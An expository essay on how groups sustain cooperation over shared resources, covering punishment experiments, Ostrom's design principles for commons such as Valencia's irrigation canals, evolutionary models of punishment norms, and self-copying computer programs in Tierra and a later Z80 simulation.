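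Players paid to fine others, although theory also predicts that nobody will, since one player bears the fee and everyone shares the benefit. For a fee of 5 to 20 cents, they could take 10 to 80 cents from someone else, and they did so more often when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. They mostly fined those who had overused the pool, but a few who had been fined took revenge on light users, whom they suspected of having fined them. Groups that could fine but not talk reached 39% of the possible gain before subtracting fees and fines, which wiped out the improvement. Groups that talked once before they could fine kept 69% after fees and fines.

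In the last version, players who already knew the game met to decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much each player should invest. Four of the six groups reached an agreement. They achieved 93% of the possible gain, and players broke the agreement only 4% of the time. The two groups without an agreement achieved 56%, with a defection rate of 42%. The number of groups is very small, and because they chose for themselves whether to make an agreement, this comparison cannot separate the effect of making rules from the effect of having members who were willing to make them.

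### Punishment without an explanation

The pool in that game reset every round, so overuse could not destroy it. Janssen and three colleagues, including Ostrom, studied a resource that players could exhaust (*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, 2010). Five players moved around a computer grid that held 210 tokens at the start and collected them by pressing a key. New tokens appeared at a rate that depended on how many were left. A group could collect about 665 tokens in a four-minute period by keeping the grid about half full for most of that time and clearing it at the end. Keeping the stock half full also gives the largest sustainable catch in the simple fishery model.

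In one experiment, 165 people in 33 groups collected tokens from a shared grid. Each group played three periods under one set of rules and three under another. Under some rules, players could exchange text messages before a period, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. Groups that could do neither emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, then sat in front of a blank screen. They emptied it even faster in their second and third periods.

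Talking raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens, from a base of roughly 300. Many players who talked agreed to wait for a set time before anyone harvested, so that the tokens could multiply. Punishment alone raised the harvest by about 4 tokens, too little to distinguish from zero. Groups that gained the power to punish after three periods without it collected less than before.

A player who is fined two tokens without an explanation may not know whether the fine was for moving too fast, taking too many tokens or harvesting in the wrong place. Players who could talk slowed down after being punished, while those who could not talk behaved no differently. Fear of retaliation also discouraged people from punishing when they could not talk. Punished players retaliated 13% of the time when talking was not possible, compared with 9% when it was.

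The benefits of talking lasted. Groups that had talked for three periods did not harvest significantly less once they could no longer talk. Groups that could both talk and punish did harvest less after losing both, but only if they had used punishment. Janssen and his colleagues suspect that punishing weakened the agreements, but the experiment does not rule out that agreements were already failing in the groups that punished.

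### One round of a public goods game

Punishment alone does better in a simpler setting, where everyone can see what counts as defecting. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2003) used a public goods game for groups of four. Each player gets 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to contribute. Every contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so it creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Players then see what the others gave and can assign them punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

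A player who contributes g, in a group that contributes G in total, therefore earns

20 − g + 0.4G − (points given) − 3 × (points received)

Suppose players A, B and C contribute everything and D contributes nothing. G is then 60, so everyone receives 24 tokens from the group project, and D also keeps its original 20. If A, B and C each give D two points, and D contributes everything in the next round, they earn:

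| | A, B and C, each | D | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, no punishment | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| First round, with punishment | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| Next round, everyone contributes | 32 | 32 | 128 |

By contributing nothing, D earned 12 tokens more than the 32 it would have earned by cooperating. Four punishment points would have cancelled that gain, so the six it received left D worse off than if it had cooperated. But the punishment also took 24 tokens from the group as a whole, and D's cooperation adds only 12 per round, so the group needs two rounds of full cooperation to recover the loss.

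Fehr and Gächter's players played six rounds without punishment and six with it. According to Sigmund (2007), contributions fell in the rounds without punishment and quickly rose to almost 100% once players could punish. This also happened when the experimenters changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Punishers in those groups gained nothing from reforming a defector, since only strangers would benefit later. Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punish largely because free-riders make them angry. That explains why an individual punishes, but not how this tendency could survive competition from second-order free-riders, who cooperate but never give up anything to punish others.

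### Does punishment waste what it gains?

Groups often end up with less money when their members can punish each other, even though they cooperate more. Engelmann and Nikiforakis list five studies with this result, including the common-pool experiments and Fehr and Gächter's. If punishing always used up the gains from cooperation, it would preserve a resource without making its users better off.

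The worked round suggests why the length of the game matters. Suppose the group has to punish D for five rounds before everyone cooperates. Compared with a group that tolerates D, it loses 24 tokens in each of those rounds, or 120 in all, and then gains 12 a round. It is still 60 tokens behind after ten rounds, but 420 ahead after 50. This calculation probably understates the long-run benefit of punishment, because contributions usually fall in groups that cannot punish.

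Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested punishment in 2008 with games that lasted 50 rounds. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports that players earned much more in the long games with punishment than in those without it. Players who could punish also contributed more, and after a while they rarely needed to punish because the threat was enough. This changed only in the last rounds, when some players tried free-riding and others punished because nobody had time left to respond, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*.

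The study answers the objection for stable groups in which punished players have little chance to retaliate. When Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players avenge punishments in a long game, they found no sign that these groups came to earn more than groups without punishment. People who live together for years usually have many chances to take revenge.

In most of these games, players also receive a fresh set of tokens each round, however much they lost in the last. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that in real life, losses often carry over. If hunters fight a lazy companion, both sides have less energy for the next day's hunt. They may then catch less, eat less and grow weaker still. Since players tend to punish most in the early rounds, such losses could build up before the threat of punishment takes effect. But without punishment, cooperation may break down.

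### When people punish cooperators

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The average contributions, out of 20, included:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
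|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions without punishment are a poor predictor of contributions with it. Students in Melbourne gave the least without punishment, 4.9, but nearly tripled their contributions when they could punish. Students in Muscat gave twice as much as those in Melbourne when there was no punishment, but they gave no more when they could punish. Across the 16 cities, punishment raised contributions in 11 and made no clear difference in the other five.

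Cities differed much less in how harshly people punished free-riders than in how they treated everyone else. Students in Boston and Melbourne rarely punished anyone who had given at least as much as they had given, but students in Muscat and Athens often did. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and people contributed less in cities where there was more of it (a rank correlation of −0.90). A free-rider who expects punishment for giving a lot as well as for giving a little has less reason to give more.

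Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was probably a high contributor. In seven cities, players who had just been punished were clearly more likely to punish cooperators in the next round. Some people may also dislike looking bad next to a generous player. A few may have punished equal contributors in the hope that everyone would give more, in which case "antisocial" is too harsh.

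Students punished cooperators more in countries where surveys show greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where people have less confidence in the courts and police. These are correlations across 16 groups of students, so they cannot establish that weak institutions cause antisocial punishment, and a few dozen undergraduates do not represent a whole country. But the results show that the power to punish can fail to help some groups even when all groups play by the same rules.

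Herrmann and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason modern states discourage revenge and punish offenders themselves. Many communities instead agree in advance who may punish whom, for what and how severely.

### How farmers in Valencia share water

The farmland around Valencia, Spain, depends on canals that farmers have shared since the Middle Ages. A farmer who takes water out of turn leaves less for those further down the canal. In 1435, 84 farmers who used two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared this arrangement with other long-lived commons, including Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests and irrigation systems in the Philippines. She found eight features that most of the successful ones shared and called them design principles.

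| Design principle | How it works in Valencia |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with burdens in proportion to benefits | Farmers take water in turn, and the order changes in a drought |
| Users help to make the rules | The farmers on each canal elect its officials |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Guards patrol the canals, and farmers watch one another |
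| Graduated sanctions | Fines are usually small and depend on how serious the offence is |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | A water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Successive governments have recognised the court |
| In large systems, smaller units within bigger ones | Each canal runs its own affairs, and the canals share the court |

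When farmers take turns drawing water, monitoring takes little effort. A farmer waiting for water has a reason to watch the one whose turn it is, and can do so while standing by the canal. Because the watcher gains personally by catching an offender, monitoring is less prone to second-order free-riding than the fines in the laboratory were.

Good monitoring also explains why small fines can be enough. As in the inspected fishery, deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a farmer has a 90% chance of being caught, a fine only slightly larger than the value of the stolen water is enough. If the chance is 5%, the fine must be more than 20 times that value. Account books of fines survive from fifteenth-century Castellón, a town up the coast with a similar system. Ostrom estimated from them that recorded offences came to less than 1% of the opportunities to steal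 water. The true rate must have been higher, because guards will have missed some thefts and ignored others.

Graduated sanctions start low and rise if the offence is serious or the offender repeats it. A first breach may be a mistake or desperation in a dry week, and a heavy fine could turn an otherwise reliable neighbour into an enemy. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed and reassures everyone else that cheats are punished. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) argues that this reassurance matters as much as deterrence, because most people will keep to a rule only while they believe that others are keeping to it too. An agreed scale of fines also removes the ambiguity that made punishment useless on the computer grid.

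### Outsiders and officials

Laboratory experiments support the principle of clear boundaries. Ostrom describes experiments by Schmitt, Swope and Walker in which six of the eight players in the common-pool game could talk and two could not. When the two outsiders could invest as much as they liked, the six reached an agreement only 31% of the time and broke it half the time, and the group achieved 6% of the possible gain. When the outsiders could invest no more than 12 tokens each, the six agreed 98% of the time and the group achieved 80% of the possible gain.

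The outsiders did some of the damage themselves. Insiders could also break the agreement and blame the outsiders, because nobody could tell who had caused a high total. The gap between the two kinds of group is very wide, although there were only three groups of each kind, and those with restricted outsiders had also done better before anyone could talk.

Limiting membership means fewer people are tempted to break the rules, but also that fewer can keep watch or help pay for a guard. Ostrom therefore doubts that anyone can work out the best rules beforehand and treats every rule change as an experiment that may fail. She found that users of many lasting commons admit people who live nearby and expect to stay, since these people have the most to lose if the resource fails.

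In the 1950s and 1960s, the governments of many developing countries took over all the land and water in their countries. Villagers' rules lost their legal force, but the governments could not afford enough staff to enforce new ones. Ostrom cites studies of forests in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa where the change did harm, because forests that legally belonged to the state were in practice open to everyone. Users also had less reason to limit their use once they no longer expected to benefit from doing so.

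Wai Fung Lam compared more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers ran some with dams of mud, rock and sticks, while national agencies ran others with modern concrete and iron works. The farmers' systems produced higher yields and more crops a year. Agencies may have taken on more difficult sites, so local control may not explain the whole difference, but better engineering clearly wasn't enough for the agencies' systems to match the farmers' results.

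Local rules also work less well when a resource extends far beyond one community. Lobsters live along the Atlantic coast from Newfoundland to the Carolinas, and swordfish migrate from the Caribbean to Iceland, so a village that protects its own waters may only be leaving more for outsiders to catch. Ostrom proposed combining local bodies with larger ones that settle disputes between them, gather scientific information and regulate resources too big for any one community.

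### Testing the principles on other cases

Ostrom drew the principles from a small number of cases, and other researchers have since checked them against many more. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported. They suggested dividing three of them, for example to separate who may use a forest from where the forest ends, and monitoring the users from monitoring the condition of the trees. In some of the studies, researchers criticized the list for leaving out important influences, such as markets and the wider political situation.

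In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) examined which combinations of Ostrom's eight design principles were associated with success in 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Rules that suited local conditions and burdens proportional to benefits were associated with success in all three settings. The importance of other principles depended on the resource. Clear limits on membership mattered more where the resource moves around, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more where it stays in place. A community therefore may not need all eight principles, and a checklist that weights them equally would be misleading.

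### The commons that left no records

All of these comparisons depend on which commons researchers can find. A community that has shared a canal for 500 years has rule books, court records and living members to interview, while one that ruined its pasture after 20 years may have left nothing. If researchers study only commons that survived, they cannot tell whether a feature helped, because those that failed may have had it too.

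Including some failures does not solve the problem if their records are incomplete. Suppose that 100 communities survived and 100 failed, that half of each group had graduated penalties, and that the penalties made no difference. The survivors' rules are all on record, but half of the failed communities that had penalties left no trace of them, and researchers count those communities as having had none. The data would then look like this:

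| | Survived | Failed | Apparent survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on record | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| No penalties on record | 50 | 75 | 40% |

Penalties would seem to raise a community's chance of survival from 40% to 67%, entirely because of missing records.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. People who trust one another find it easier to agree on rules, and they might have looked after their forest even without rules. A community whose fish are disappearing may stop paying guards because there is little left to protect. Some resources may have survived because they regrow quickly, whatever the rules. Much of the evidence on penalties covers fairly short periods, so it is hard to tell whether strict enforcement came before success or after trouble.

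A randomised trial avoids these problems, because researchers choose the communities before anyone knows which will succeed. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in six countries that introduced community monitoring of forests and water in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring within the year. On average, the 400 used the resource somewhat less than the comparison communities, and their members knew more about its condition and were more satisfied with how it was managed.

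The effects were modest, but outsiders had started the monitoring, and users had no part in designing the experiment. The trial is good evidence that monitoring can help even in communities that had not developed it themselves. It did not test graduated penalties or the other principles, and one year is too short to show whether a forest or a water supply will last.

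## How restraint and willingness to punish spread

Farmers who see a neighbour doing well by taking water out of turn can start doing the same next season. Human defection spreads mostly by this kind of copying, so it can spread much faster than a cheating gene. By the odds rule, a habit with a 10% advantage that starts with one person in 1,000 takes 72 rounds of copying to reach half the population. That would take about 1,800 years if children learned the habit only from their parents. It would take 72 years if people compared results with their neighbours once a year, and six years if they did so once a month.

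Imitation also makes defection easier to undo, since a farmer can go back to waiting for a turn as soon as that seems better. Parents can teach restraint before a child can discover that cheating pays. Reputation also matters, because a cheat whose neighbours refuse to lend tools no longer seems worth copying.

Punishing is also a habit that people can copy or drop. A rule that depends on punishment lasts only if enough people keep punishing despite having a reason to stop.

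### Why punishers fall behind

Groups of lobster fishers in Maine claim stretches of sea and keep outsiders away. Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, report that the fishers first warn an intruder, then destroy the intruder's equipment if the visits continue. Destroying equipment is illegal, and usually one fisher does it alone and in secret, taking the risk while the whole group benefits.

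Sethi and Somanathan built a model to see whether such people could survive in competition with neighbours who leave the risk to them. It contains three types of villager. Defectors harvest as much as suits them. Punishers limit their harvest and sanction every defector. Second-order free-riders limit their harvest but never sanction anyone. Their earnings are

second-order free-rider: l(A − w)

punisher: l(A − w) − γD

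defector: h(A − w) − δP

A restrained villager spends l days harvesting, and a defector spends a larger number, h. A is the value of a day's harvest, which falls as the villagers' total days of harvesting rise, and w is what a day's work would earn elsewhere. D and P are the numbers of defectors and punishers. Each sanction costs the punisher γ and the defector δ.

Suppose a village has 100 people, l is 10 days, h is 15 and w is 3. A day's harvest is worth 5 if everyone holds back and 4 if everyone defects. A sanction costs the punisher 0.1 and the defector 0.2. The villagers then earn:

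| Punishers | Second-order free-riders | Defectors | Punisher earns | Second-order free-rider earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| 60 | 39 | 1 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – | – | 15.0 |

With 60 punishers, defecting is the worst choice. Punishing is never the best choice, however, so villagers who copy their most successful neighbours will keep restraining themselves but stop punishing. Once only 30 punishers are left, defectors earn the most, and the village moves toward the outcome in the last row of the table, where everyone is poorer.

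This decline can be very slow. Punishers earn less than second-order free-riders only when there is somebody to punish, and with one defector in the village the difference is just 0.1 (second row). If there were always one defector, and habits spread in proportion to what they earned, punishers would take about 80 rounds to fall from 60 to 50. If the defectors disappear before then, punishers and second-order free-riders earn the same and the decline stops.

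Sethi and Somanathan proved that the village has two kinds of stable outcome. In one, everybody defects. A lone punisher there would have to sanction 99 people and would earn 0.2, while the defectors earned almost 15. In the other, there are no defectors, and the village is a mixture of punishers and second-order free-riders with enough punishers to keep defection unprofitable. That requires

δP > (h − l)(A − w)

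The right-hand side is what a defector gains by harvesting for longer. In the example this gain is 10, so more than 50 of the 100 villagers must be punishers. The condition does not include γ, the burden of punishing, but γ does affect how large a wave of defectors the village can survive.

The second outcome can break down because nothing restores the number of punishers after it drops. If new defectors keep appearing and nothing else changes, each one reduces the number of punishers a little further, and the norm eventually fails. The norm can last if new punishers and second-order free-riders also keep appearing, but only for some values of the costs and sanctions.

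### How a rise in prices can destroy a norm

A norm can fail even if nobody's character changes. When the harvest sells for more, defectors gain more from each extra day, while the sanctions stay the same. In the example village, the number of punishers needed rises quickly with the price:

| Value of a day's harvest | Left after the wage of 3 | Defector's extra gain | Punishers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
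| 5 | 2 | 10 | More than 50 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | More than 75 |
| 7 | 4 | 20 | More than 100 |

At a value of 7, the norm could not survive even if every villager were a punisher. The price has risen by 40%, but the gain from defecting has doubled because wages have stayed the same. Better nets or saws have the same effect because they also increase what a day's work brings in.

With 60 punishers, the price of timber can rise by up to 8% without changing how the villagers behave. Just above 8%, defectors earn the most and the norm begins to break down. The norm may not recover even when the price falls back. If the number of punishers has dropped to 30 by then, defectors still earn the most at the old price, as in the third row of the earlier table. A brief boom in timber prices could therefore end a custom that had lasted for centuries.

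Contact with the outside world tends to raise prices and bring in new equipment. It also weakens sanctions, because being shunned by the village matters less to someone with friends and work elsewhere. Higher wages would help by making extra harvesting less worthwhile, but Sethi and Somanathan think higher wages have often arrived too late.

As in the fishery models, some of the resource survives if harvesting becomes unprofitable before the stock is too small to recover. Sethi and Somanathan suspect that forests are more likely to disappear than inshore fisheries.

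The main historical case is the forests of Kumaun, in northern India, where sanctions failed for a different reason. Before the British conquest in 1815, nearly every forest belonged to a particular village, and neighbouring villages recognised the boundaries. Between 1911 and 1917 the colonial government took over large areas to supply timber for railways. Villagers protested and set huge fires. In 1925 the government gave way and opened the less valuable oak forests to all residents of Kumaun. Any resident could now legally cut wood in another village's forest, and over the next five years the forests were cut down faster than ever before. In 1931 the conservator of forests wrote that "the oak is melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator."

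Somanathan had studied these forests before he and Sethi built the model, so Kumaun is more an illustration of the model than a test of it. Sethi and Somanathan also give no numerical values for their equations, a gap noted in SES Library, an online collection of models. The model predicts that norms will fail suddenly and recover with difficulty, but without those values a forester cannot use it to calculate how large a price rise is safe.

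Sethi and Somanathan's model still differs from a rival theory in its prediction about recovery. Many economists explain lasting cooperation by saying that people who will meet again have selfish reasons to treat each other well. That theory allows almost any pattern, including a village that switches between restraint and plunder forever. Real communities tend to stay as they are, whether they cooperate or not, and Sethi and Somanathan's model explains why.

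### Punishing people who do not punish

An obvious remedy is to punish second-order free-riders too. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this in a 1986 simulation, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each of 20 agents could defect, gaining 3 points and taking 1 from each of the others. Anyone who saw the defection could give up 2 points to fine the defector 9. Under what Axelrod called a metanorm, agents could also give up 2 points to fine someone 9 for seeing a defection and not punishing it. Successful agents left more copies of themselves, with occasional mutations.

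Axelrod ran the version with the metanorm five times for 100 generations, and the norm against defecting took hold every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations they saw nearly the same result as Axelrod, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed.

The norm collapsed because it had worked so well. Once defections were rare, agents had few chances to show whether they would punish, so willingness to punish could drift downwards without any penalty. The few remaining defections were unlikely to be seen, so agents who ignored them were seldom caught. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm lasted in almost all runs, because more frequent defections exposed those who failed to punish. When they made the metanorm's fines and fees ten times smaller, which they thought more realistic, the norm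 collapsed quickly. In real life, for example, people rarely criticise colleagues for failing to complain about someone who is late for a meeting.

The metanorm also rests on the assumption that anyone who punishes defectors is equally willing to punish non-punishers. Otherwise, an agent could punish defectors but leave others to punish the non-punishers, which would move the free-riding up a level. Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model avoided this problem by letting people punish at every level without end, but Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, wrote that this "seems like a mathematical trick." Sethi and Somanathan cite field studies of fishing communities in which sanctions against people who fail to punish appear unlikely, and one in which they were ruled out altogether.

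### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd proposed a less demanding solution. People copy those who do well, but they also tend to copy whatever most others do. If p is the share of people who punish, their model changes it in each round by

p(1 − p)[(1 − α)g + α(2p − 1)]

where g is how far punishers are ahead in earnings, on a scale from −1 to 1, and α is the strength of the tendency to copy the majority, from 0 to 1. The second term in the brackets is positive when more than half the group punishes, so conformity then helps punishers, and it hurts them when they are a minority.

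Conformity would have to be very strong to protect cooperation without any punishment. Defectors would be so far ahead that α would have to exceed 0.5, and at that strength no new practice could ever spread, however useful. Protecting punishment takes much less, because punishers fall behind only when somebody slips up. When nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, conformity keeps punishment going if α is greater than about

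e × (cost of punishing / cost of being punished)

where e is how often people who mean to cooperate fail to. If they fail 1% of the time and a punishment costs the target three times as much as the punisher, an α of about 0.003 is enough. Punishment then keeps cooperation going, provided the fines add up to more than cooperating costs.

If people also punish non-punishers, α can be even smaller, because this punishment is needed only when one person makes a mistake and another then fails to punish it. Each further level of punishment multiplies the required α by Ne, where N is the group size and e is the error rate. With 1% errors, each level halves the required α in a group of 50 but raises it in a group of more than 100.

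There is good evidence that people copy majorities. Henrich and Boyd cite experiments on difficult problems, voting and shared resources, and later experiments have found that people punish more when others around them do. These findings support the model's main assumption, but the experiments did not test whether conformity can sustain a norm for generations. Conformity also cannot explain how punishment begins. In a village where most people defect and do not punish, copying the majority preserves both behaviors.

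### Freedom to stay out

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) models how punishers can first become common. People in the model can stay out of the joint project and live on a small, fixed income. When everybody in the project defects, it produces nothing, so people leave. Those who remain are in smaller groups, where contributors get more back. If a project triples every contribution and splits the result among five people, a contributor gets back 0.6 for each unit contributed. If only two take part, a contributor gets back 1.5, so contributing is profitable. Cooperators can then return, including some punishers, who have few defectors to punish. Defectors may invade again, but each time cooperators return, punishers get another chance to become common.

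EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a tutorial on the model, concludes that people are more likely to enforce cooperation in projects they were free to avoid. Its example of a project nobody can avoid is protecting the climate, where defection is widespread.

The model applies only if people can live tolerably outside the project, which a farmer in Valencia whose fields depend on one canal cannot do. It also applies only if people who withdraw stop using the resource, since someone who leaves a fishing cooperative but keeps fishing is a defector.

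### Paying for sanctions in advance

People can also pay for punishment before anyone has done anything wrong, much as a village might hire a guard. In this arrangement, called pool punishment, members who want sanctions pay into a fund used to punish defectors. In a 2010 model, Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared pool punishment with punishment by individuals.

This makes free-riding more tempting, because a guard has to be paid even when everyone behaves. A villager who doesn't contribute saves money every season, whereas someone who refuses to punish gains nothing when nobody defects. But it also makes free-riders much easier to find, because the treasurer has a list of who has paid. In Axelrod's simulation, agents could discover who was unwilling to punish only when somebody defected.

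In Sigmund and colleagues' model, pool punishment beat punishment by individuals only if the fund also penalised people who had not paid into it. In a later laboratory experiment, players likewise set up pool punishment only when it also penalised these second-order free-riders, but punishment by individuals was more stable than the theory had predicted.

Communities that share resources do use such funds. Some villages in Kumaun pay watchmen from voluntary contributions, and Sethi and Somanathan report that the watchmen become more vigilant as their pay rises. Sethi and Somanathan extended their own model to this case by letting villagers sanction neighbours who don't contribute. In the extended model, the fund can last if those sanctions hurt enough and it is easy to see who has paid. A fund therefore only partly solves second-order free-riding, but it helps because checking whether people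 have paid is much easier than checking what they would do.

### When people can choose their group

Groups that punish may also win because people join them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 people in seven groups of 12 over 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each player chose between a public goods game with sanctions and one without. The stakes and fines were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's game, but players shared the proceeds only with others who had made the same choice. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Players who had chosen sanctions could spend theirs on fines or rewards, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token.

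A player who contributed nothing in a full group of twelve gained about 17 tokens by it, so six tokens' worth of punishment was enough to cancel the gain. Players saw the average results of both games before choosing, which let them follow success. The first and last rounds looked very different, according to the figures in Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*:

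| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Players, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Players, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Full cooperation without any fines would have earned each player 52 tokens, so the players who chose sanctions ended up very close to the maximum. Before the fifth round they earned about six tokens less per round than the others, and afterwards about six more. Six of the 84 players were still in the society without sanctions at the end, although the original abstract, quoted on a blog by Bownds (2006), describes it as "fully depopulated".

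At first, more cooperative people may have preferred the game with sanctions. This preference cannot explain the final result, because by then almost everyone had moved to that game, including people who would have contributed little elsewhere.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich, the result met every criterion they had set beforehand. In Oxford, only 64% of players had chosen sanctions by the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. Between 53% and 69% of players in each city chose sanctions in the first round, so the early reluctance to choose them in the original experiment was not general.

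This is the best evidence outside models for any of the proposed solutions, and it makes second-order free-riding look less dangerous than the theory suggests. Depending on the city, an average of only 16% to 30% of high contributors punished anyone. Some of the rest may have had nobody to punish, but many were probably leaving it to others. The computer shuffled the order of the players each round, so nobody could single out a person who had failed to punish earlier. Cooperation still survived for 30 rounds, which fits the argument that punishers lose little when defectors are rare.

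Thirty rounds are too few to rule out the slow loss of punishers that occurs in Sethi and Somanathan's village. The players could also reward one another, so fines may not fully explain the result, and moving between groups was free, which it seldom is for a family with land. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against applying the result to places with other cultural traditions, although they cite a similar experiment in Turkey that reached the same main conclusion. The experiment shows that people will move to a group that punishes, but it doesn't show how such a group comes to exist, because the researchers designed the sanctions in advance.

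### Norms that do harm

These mechanisms can preserve almost any behaviour. Boyd and Richerson called their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, and the algebra in Henrich and Boyd's model bears this out. Leaving aside mistakes, a person who follows the norm is ahead of one who breaks it by

(number of punishers × fine) − cost of following the norm

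The norm's benefit to the group does not affect how stable the norm is, because rule-breakers share that benefit too. The norm would be just as stable if the benefit were zero or negative.

Suppose the 100 households of the example village must each spend 5 a year on a feast they would all rather skip. If 60 punishers each impose a penalty of 0.2 on anyone who refuses, a household that stays away saves 5 but loses 12. Everyone therefore keeps spending, and the village wastes 500 a year. A norm could sustain overuse of a resource in the same way, for instance if fishers shunned anyone who reported illegal catches. Richerson and Henrich (2012) likewise argue that institutions can sustain behaviour that burdens individuals, whether or not it solves a problem for the group.

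Henrich and Boyd argue that useful norms spread because they make groups richer. Richer groups may grow faster or win wars, and people in poorer groups may copy them, as players in the sanctions experiment moved to where earnings were higher. Copying works against harmful norms only if people can see a better-off group and recognise what makes it better off. If all the villages in the district hold the same feast, the villagers have no village without it to copy.

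A harmful norm, like a useful one, can also collapse when too few people enforce it. If fewer than 25 households in the example punished those who stayed away, households would do better by refusing to attend and the feast would start to disappear, though a strong habit of copying the majority could delay this. Reformers would need to persuade 36 of the 60 punishers to stop punishing, but those 36 could still attend the feast.

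## Computer programs that copy themselves

Some computer programs write complete copies of themselves into memory. They share the computer's memory, its processor time, or an allowance of energy that the researchers hand out. In two experiments 35 years apart, some of these programs evolved to live off the others. These parasites mostly stayed in check, although the reasons are less clear than they first appear.

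### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that Ray started with a single program he had written. The 80-instruction program only measured itself, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there. Memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Once about 375 programs had nearly filled it, the system began deleting some, mainly the oldest and those that had caused the most errors. The system also flipped bits at random, so copies sometimes differed from the original.

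A single flipped bit could produce a parasite. Ray's program used short patterns to mark where its copying code began and where the whole program ended. One mutation made the first marker match the second, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much. Its offspring had no copying code, but Tierra let programs run, though not overwrite, each other's code, so the offspring could find and use a neighbour's copying code.

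These parasites competed with their hosts for space and processor time but did not harm them directly. They spread where the system favoured short programs. As hosts became rare, fewer parasites had copying code within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the system deleted them sooner, and the hosts recovered. Yeast that live on table sugar go through a similar cycle for a similar reason. A host always has its own copying code within reach, just as a yeast cooperator always keeps a little of its own sugar.

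A program could copy itself quickly without being a parasite. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. A program that is faster because it wastes fewer steps takes only space from its neighbours.

Some hosts became immune to the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite then evolved that could exploit them. Other hosts took control of a parasite's processor when the parasite ran their copying code, and used it to copy themselves. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Some of the relatives evolved to depend on one another, and could copy themselves only when a similar program was next to them in memory. Then a 27-instruction cheater appeared that sat between two of them and took over execution as it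 passed from one to the other.

Ray reported that a few communities died out, but he attributed this to mutation rather than parasites. The system made roughly one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, 3% to 8% of the copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error, compared with 33% to 63% for a 1,000-instruction program. Two communities died shortly after their programs had grown to about 1,000 instructions. Parasites may have kept communities varied. In one trial, Ray put 20 sizes of host together and only eight survived. When he added a parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

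### Programs that can steal energy

Tierra's parasites borrowed code without damaging it, but in *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave programs a way to damage what they shared. The researchers filled a simulated computer with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a simple processor. None could copy itself at the start.

In each round, the computer gives every program 24 units of energy and joins it with a partner in one loop of memory, where each can read and overwrite the other. Every operation uses 1 unit, and the program with more energy is more likely to act next. At the end of the round, the computer cuts the loop in half. A program has reproduced if it has written its own code over its partner's.

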